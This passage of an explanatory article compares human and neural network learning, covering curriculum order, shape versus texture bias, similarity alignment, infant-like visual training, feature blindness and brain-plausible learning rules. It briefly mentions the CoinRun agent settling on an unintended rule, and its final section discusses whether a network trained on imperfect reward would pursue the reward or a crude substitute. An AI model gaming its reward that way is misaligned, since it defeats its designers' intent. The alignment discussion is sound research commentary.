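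Participants sorted 240 bugs in five blocks of 48 and saw the right answer after each bug. A quarter of the bugs each participant saw were exceptions, but the order differed among three groups. In the simple-to-complex group, the share of exceptions rose from 0% in the first block to 50% in the last. In the complex-to-simple group, it fell from 50% to 0%. The group with no curriculum saw 25% in every block.

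For each block, the researchers identified which of ten strategies best matched a person's answers. Without a curriculum, 47.6% of people were following the rule alone by the third block, while 25.4% had learned the rule and its exceptions. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but other evidence also suggests that people relied on the rule early on. In the first block, people without a curriculum classified only 44% of the exceptions correctly, which is worse than guessing, as would happen if they applied the rule to every bug. At first they also answered exceptions as quickly as other bugs, but from the third block on they took about 8% to 11% longer on exceptions.

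Rubruck and colleagues then trained one network per participant on the same bugs in the same order. Each network had a hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and started from small weights. The table shows which strategy people and networks used in a final test without feedback.

| Order of training | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule alone | Networks: rule alone |
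|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| No curriculum | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The results look alike partly because the researchers fitted the networks to the human data. They tried 35 combinations of step size and random noise in the hidden units, and chose the one that best matched people's accuracy across all three orders. They also fitted a lapse rate, the share of answers that a network gives at random, which was 30%. The similarity therefore doesn't show that people and networks share a mechanism. The fitting is less likely to explain the benefit of the simple-to-complex order, because networks learned the exceptions better with that order in 34 of the 35 combinations.

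The harm from the complex-to-simple order may come mostly from forgetting, since the last block contained no exceptions. When the networks trained on one more block with the usual mix of bugs, the harm disappeared, but a smaller benefit from the simple-to-complex order remained. People didn't get an extra block, so forgetting may also explain some of their low score.

Learning in stages, as described earlier, suggests one reason why the rule helps with the exceptions. If the features are z₁, z₂ and z₃, each +1 or −1, and z₂ determines the rule, the label is

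½ · (z₂ − z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃)

In this order, each term adds at most one new feature, so the task has a leap of 1. A learner that already uses z₂ should more easily discover that z₁ and z₃ matter. The human data are consistent with this. Without a curriculum, 30.4% of people following the rule had learned the exceptions by the next block, compared with 11.5% of people using other strategies. But attentive people may be better at learning both the rule and the exceptions.

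### Unlearning a simple rule

In a second experiment, 1,027 new participants learned to sort a different set of bugs before the main task. For some, the answer depended on one feature, and for others, on the XOR of two. Rubruck and colleagues predicted that people who had practised ignoring two features would have more to unlearn, and so gain more from the simple-to-complex order.

The prediction held. After one-feature practice, the simple-to-complex order raised the share of people who had learned the rule and exceptions by the last block from 41.7% to 78.8%. After XOR practice, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%. The networks showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on exceptions rose by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after XOR practice. This agreement is stronger evidence than the first because the researchers kept the earlier settings and fitted only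 two new lapse rates.

In the networks, the cause seems to lie in the hidden layer. After one-feature practice, its responses to the eight bugs varied along little more than one direction (a participation ratio of 1.09), compared with about three after XOR practice (2.93). When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer and trained only the output weights, the simple-to-complex order still helped, but it helped equally after both kinds of practice. The frozen networks also started from much larger weights, so freezing was not the only change.

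The researchers inferred what people attended to from how much they slowed down when a feature changed from one bug to the next. Nobody measured the equivalent in people's brains. People who had focused most narrowly on one feature during practice gained most from the simple-to-complex order. That fits the explanation, but a learner quite unlike a neural network could behave the same way if it learned common patterns first and found ignored features hard to recover.

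### Shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and networks classify pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Both sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, did so 22.1% of the time.

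The training images may explain much of this, because texture is often enough to label them. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the right label was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. They repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the patch network was trained on the repainted photographs, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs classified images by shape 81% of the time in the original test, so its architecture was already capable of using shape.

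In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that the older networks relied mainly on texture. They point out that the textures in the mixed pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

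Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs and 20 participants, who chose from written category names. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large squares disrupts the overall shape, while shuffling 36 smaller ones also disrupts local shapes such as a wheel or an ear. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

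| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

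Shuffling the squares reduced the older ResNet-50's accuracy to 28% even though each square kept its texture, so the network needed local shapes as well as texture. This agrees with *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, which concluded that networks use short edges and the relations between them but seem not to represent how the parts form a whole. But smoothing the texture reduced the older network's accuracy by a fifth and barely affected people's, so the network did depend on texture more than people do.

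The modern training recipe brought the same architecture much closer to people. Part of the gain may come from training on similarly altered images, since some recipes cut or mask them. Other modern networks still did poorly. With 36 shuffled squares, EfficientNet scored only 24.0% and MobileNetV3 21.7%. Shuffling also creates false edges between squares, so the test partly measures how well a viewer handles strange images.

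Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a further problem with the mixed pictures when they asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. Agreement between people was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. If people often couldn't tell what the texture was, their choice of shape is weaker evidence that they prefer shape.

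The usual score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape preference, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When standard convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21%. The original figures therefore exaggerate the contrast between people and networks, though people still recognise altered pictures better than most of these networks do.

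### Learning what people find similar

Networks can also label pictures correctly while organising them differently from people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing models' and people's choices of the odd one out in sets of three pictures. When the pictures showed very different things, standard vision models matched the majority's choice between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One model treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds.

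A classifier trained on labels has to separate lizards from leaves, but it can do that without placing lizards closer to fish than to leaves. People's similarity judgements supply information about which categories belong closer together. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large model until its similarity judgements resembled human ones. They then used it to judge many sets of ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned other models to reproduce those judgements.

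The models' agreement with people rose to between 66% and 69%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. When the models had only one labelled example of each class, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

These gains suggest that human judgements contain information missing from ordinary labels that helps models on new data. They don't show that the models now make judgements the way people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, which engineers may not want to copy. The method also ignores context, even though a lizard and a leaf might belong together if the question is about camouflage.

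### Earlier experience

An adult sorting unfamiliar bugs has already had decades of practice at seeing. That practice began in infancy with poor eyesight, which some researchers think helped. Blurred, low-contrast vision hides fine texture but preserves large shapes, so an infant may learn those first.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. In the version that favoured shape most, the share of shape-based answers on mixed pictures rose from 34% to 90%. A more moderate version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary pictures (65.0% against 63.0%).

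Contrast mattered more than blur. A network trained on pictures that changed only in contrast reached 73%, compared with 41% for one trained on pictures that changed only in blur. Order mattered too, because networks that saw the same range of picture quality in random order relied less on shape. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also found that imitating infant vision made networks more robust to damaged pictures.

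The percentages for shape come from the disputed mixed pictures, but Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose objects are arranged to form a hidden shape. The network trained on developing vision identified 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for a standard network. They also compare the early appearance of the networks' shape preference with child development. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* cites evidence that children begin to recognise objects by their overall shape at 18 to 24 months. The match in timing is weak evidence, because Lu and colleagues chose how many months of childhood each stage of training represented.

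A network that has learned to favour shape may not keep that preference. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar figures made of coloured patches into five categories. Each category had its own overall shape and a second feature, such as a patch of a certain colour in a certain place. In some experiments, every training picture had its category's second feature, but only 80% had the category's shape.

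People kept using the shape and overlooked the patch, even though the patch predicted the category better. Networks often relied on the non-shape feature, and did so more as it became more predictive. This happened even when Malhotra and colleagues started with networks trained to favour shape and froze their convolutional layers. Some people did use the figure's overall colour when it predicted the category. But people generally learned only one of the two features, much like networks that ignore a second feature that would also suffice.

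Judged by the training data, the networks' solution was the better one here. People's strong expectations protect them from some shortcuts because designers usually share those expectations. In a task where the small patch was what mattered, the same expectations would lead people to the unintended solution.

### Acting and explaining

A person who finds a set of examples ambiguous can seek new ones. A child who wonders whether "star" means a shape or a place can move the star and ask what it is now. This creates an example of the kind missing from the stars and moons training set, where shape and place always matched. A network trained on a fixed collection of pictures cannot add such an example.

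But learners that choose their own actions can still settle on unintended rules. The rats moved around their maze and still used the smell of the paint, and the CoinRun agent still learned to run to the right. Both could earn their reward without looking for cases where their rule would fail. People may have an advantage because they can seek out such cases deliberately. The bug experiments couldn't measure this advantage, since participants couldn't choose which bug came next. If they had been able to, their results might have looked less like those of networks.

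A teacher can also settle the ambiguity by telling the learner that the shape matters and the location doesn't. But an explanation helps only if the learner can use it. Malhotra and colleagues removed the shapes from their figures and told participants what type of local feature to look for, and participants still failed to learn the categories. They apparently had trouble using the feature as well as finding it.

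The evidence that learning from language makes networks more like people is suggestive at best. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with text, came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. But it also differed from the other networks in its training data and method, so the text may not be the reason. A caption that names the object in a picture is also much less informative than an explanation of which features define it. In the odd-one-out tests, Google's multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better standard vision models, but did worse than the models fine-tuned on similarity.

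### How the brain might correct its errors

Networks compute the gradient with backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists several ways this conflicts with what scientists know about the brain. For example, the error has to travel backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards, and each neuron has to wait for the ones ahead of it before it can adjust.

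Some of these conflicts may be less serious than they look. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can learn even if the error travels back through fixed random weights. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reviews models that approximate backpropagation using only the activity of neighbouring neurons. The more recent *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model that learns continuously instead of alternating between predicting and learning. These models show that the brain could do something like gradient descent, but not that it does.

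*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different rule, prospective configuration. Backpropagation changes the weights, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct answer better, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

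Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because it has injured its ear. A minimal network for this has one input (the river), one hidden unit and two outputs (sound and smell). If the input and all three weights are 1, both outputs are 1, but the correct value for sound is now 0.

Backpropagation lowers the weight to the sound output and the weight into the hidden unit. Lowering the weight into the hidden unit also weakens the correct expectation of salmon. Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at ⅔, a compromise between its input and the two correct outputs. At that level the smell output would be too low, so the weight to smell increases and makes up for most of the loss. The table shows one update, with step sizes of 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration,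 so that the sound output falls by about the same amount in both cases.

| | Weight into hidden unit | Weight to sound | Weight to smell | New sound output | New smell output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

In simulations, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the network updated its weights after every example, and it forgot less when tasks alternated. Song and colleagues compared both rules with earlier experiments on people and animals. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, and the background colour indicated the direction of the push. After training, the push previously paired with blue sometimes came with a red background. This changed how people later moved when the background was blue,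 as if they had inferred the blue situation from the push. A small network reproduced this change with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation.

This is indirect evidence about the brain, because the simulations explain results that were already known and nobody observed the learning rule in neurons. The tests also measured speed, forgetting and accuracy, not reliance on shortcuts. A different learning rule could still matter for shortcuts, since changing the optimiser changed how much networks relied on an added pixel. But it would not supply the information needed to choose between two solutions that fit every example equally well.

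### Values that no reward signal specifies

People also learn what to care about. The brain's reward signals respond to things such as food, warmth, relief from pain and other people's approval. Yet people come to value honesty, a stranger's welfare or an elegant proof, which those signals don't measure directly. Many would refuse a drug that stimulated the brain's reward system for the rest of their lives, because they care more about their families or their work than about the reward.

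Some alignment researchers take this as evidence about artificial networks. If reward can lead people to values it never specified, a network trained with an imperfect reward might acquire values its designers would welcome but could not write down. It would not necessarily pursue the reward or some crude substitute for it.

The main objection is that reward was only one cause of human values. It acted on human brains, with inborn drives, long childhoods and other people to learn from, and a network differs in most of these respects. The same training signal can lead different learners to different results. In the earlier regression example, changing the starting point alone changed the solution. In the study by Malhotra and colleagues, people and networks saw the same figures but came to rely on different features.

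A language model can learn what people value from their writing without acting on those values, so learning from human text doesn't necessarily make it more like people. The comparison is also biased because people judge how well human values turned out by those same values. The human case shows that reward can produce values it does not specify, but not how often training a network would produce values that people share.
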